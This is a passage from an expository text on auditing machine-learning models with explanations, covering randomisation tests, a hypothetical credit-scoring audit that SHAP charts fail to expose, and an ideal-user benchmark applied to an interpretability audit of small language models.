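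*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The auditor chooses a number T that measures how strongly the explanation supports her claim, computes it for the real model and for B randomised ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised models with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random models seldom produce such strong support. The lowest possible p is 0.05 with 19 randomised models and 0.17 with five. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) used five for a weather-forecasting model, though it compared the maps directly instead of calculating p. The random models' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's maps. This is good evidence that the maps depend on training, but not that they show the right causes of a storm.

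Finally, the auditor can plant a fault and see whether her procedure would catch it.

A hypothetical audit shows how the tests might work together. A bank gives an auditor SHAP charts for 50 applicants aged 30 to 55, and the bar for age is close to zero in every chart. She is inclined to report that the model ignores age. Stated as a prediction, her claim is that changing only an applicant's age will almost never change the decision.

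| What she assumes | How she tests it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The charts come from the model in use | She recomputes them by querying the live system | They match |
| The short bars reflect something the model learned | She makes the same charts for 19 copies with random weights | The bars for age are at least as short in 12 of them, so p = 0.65 |
| The charts would reveal a penalty for age | She subtracts 30 points from the scores of everyone over 60, who make up 5% of applicants, and makes the charts again | Each bar for age moves by only 1.5 points |
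| Other applicants get the same treatment | She changes the ages of 3,000 random applicants | 240 decisions change, all when the new age is over 60 |

The model penalises people over 60, so her claim is false. The second and third tests also explain why the charts misled her. All 50 people were close to the average age, so even a random model would tend to give them short bars, and a large penalty on older people would hardly show. If she had stopped after the first test, she would have confirmed that the charts were genuine and approved the model.

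The last test would have answered the question without any charts. When an auditor can query a model freely, an explanation is mainly useful for suggesting which feature to change and over what range, and these charts didn't help with either. But the test can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 65-year-old with a 25-year-old's credit history, so the auditor should check that the changed cases resemble people who might apply.

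An explanation doesn't contain the right answers, so auditors need other evidence to claim that a model makes mistakes. Hall and colleagues trained a model to predict credit-card defaults. A SHAP ranking put the customer's most recent repayment status first, which seems sensible. But when they compared predictions with outcomes, they found that the model often missed defaults by customers who had just paid on time, and often predicted defaults by customers who had been late but went on to pay. The ranking correctly showed that the model relied most on recent repayment status, but only the errors showed that it relied on it too heavily.

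### How much could an ideal auditor gain?

If people make poor decisions with an explanation, the fault may lie with them or with the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate the two by asking how well an ideal user would do. They describe a decision with four ingredients:

- the state, which is the fact that the user doesn't know, such as whether a model is faulty;
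- the action, such as approving or rejecting it;
- the utility, a score for each combination of action and state;
- the signals, which are everything the user sees before acting, including the explanation.

The ideal user knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score with the signals V is

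R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ].

Without signals, she would always take the action that is best on average. The difference between the two scores is the most anyone could gain from the signals.

An earlier example shows why this is useful. One model in ten relied on a scanner's tag, and heat maps highlighted the tag for 90% of the models that relied on it and 80% of those that didn't. If every correct verdict scores 1, an ideal auditor without the maps approves every model and is right 90% of the time. When a map highlights the tag, the chance that the model relies on it rises only from 10% to 11%, so she still approves every model and the maps don't improve her score.

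Now suppose that approving a faulty model carries a loss of 10 and rejecting a sound one carries a loss of 1. Without the maps, her best option is to reject every model, for an average loss of 0.90. With them, she can approve the models whose tag doesn't light up, which lowers the average loss to 0.82. The same maps are now useful because the losses have changed.

Researchers can then compare real users with this benchmark. Guo and colleagues did so for two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and heat maps over the text raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so much of the gain may have depended little on which words were highlighted. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between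 −2 and +1 percentage points. People could already do this well from the text, and the explanations added hardly any information beyond their own answers, so researchers could have used the benchmark to predict the poor result before running the study.

Guo and colleagues also worked through an audit, for which they trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and the other on harmless ones. In each test, the auditor saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments. A correct verdict scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

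The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, described what each feature responded to, and the auditor saw the descriptions of the one to five most important features.

For an ideal auditor, the descriptions became more valuable up to the third feature and then levelled off. By then, the descriptions alone gave her about 96% of the possible gain, but the actual auditor gained much less.

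| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor failed to extract information that was there, and suggest training as one remedy. But Qwen3-14B was also the auditor, so the figures don't show what human auditors would gain. The instructions cast Qwen as a security analyst only when it was given the features, which could account for some of the small gain. They also asked whether the model was toxic or harmful, while the scoring depended on how the model had been trained.

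The benchmark is demanding because the ideal auditor knows how often each description accompanies each of these two models. She could exploit any difference between them, including one unrelated to toxicity. Someone who meets an unfamiliar model has to rely on assumptions instead. The gap between real and ideal auditors therefore reflects not knowing what the descriptions indicate, as well as any carelessness in reading them.

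### What the remedies cost, and who has tried them

| Remedy | Main cost | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for bending | Computing time that grows with the cube of the number of features, unless training uses the cheaper version | 54 people changed predictions; none audited a model |
| Monotonic constraints | Little accuracy on large credit datasets, more if a constraint is wrong | The benchmark measured models, not readers |
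| Models short enough to read | Possibly accuracy, if the task needs a complicated model | Lay readers, who missed most of the gaps |
| Explanation-guided learning | Someone has to mark the training pictures | None in the 2026 experiments |
| Tests of assumptions | Many queries, and access to the weights for random copies | Researchers used them on their own models |
| Comparison with an ideal user | Many examples in which the right verdict is known | People in two decision tasks; a language model in the audit |

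In the study closest to an audit, practitioners examined Balayn and colleagues' bird classifier. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many faults they found by testing their guesses.

The methods also differ in who can use them and what access they require. Only the developer can add a penalty or a constraint, and must do so before the audit begins. An auditor who arrives later needs only permission to query the model to change its inputs. With the same access, she can plant a fault by altering the scores after the model returns them. To make random copies of the model, she needs the model itself, which an outside auditor often doesn't get.
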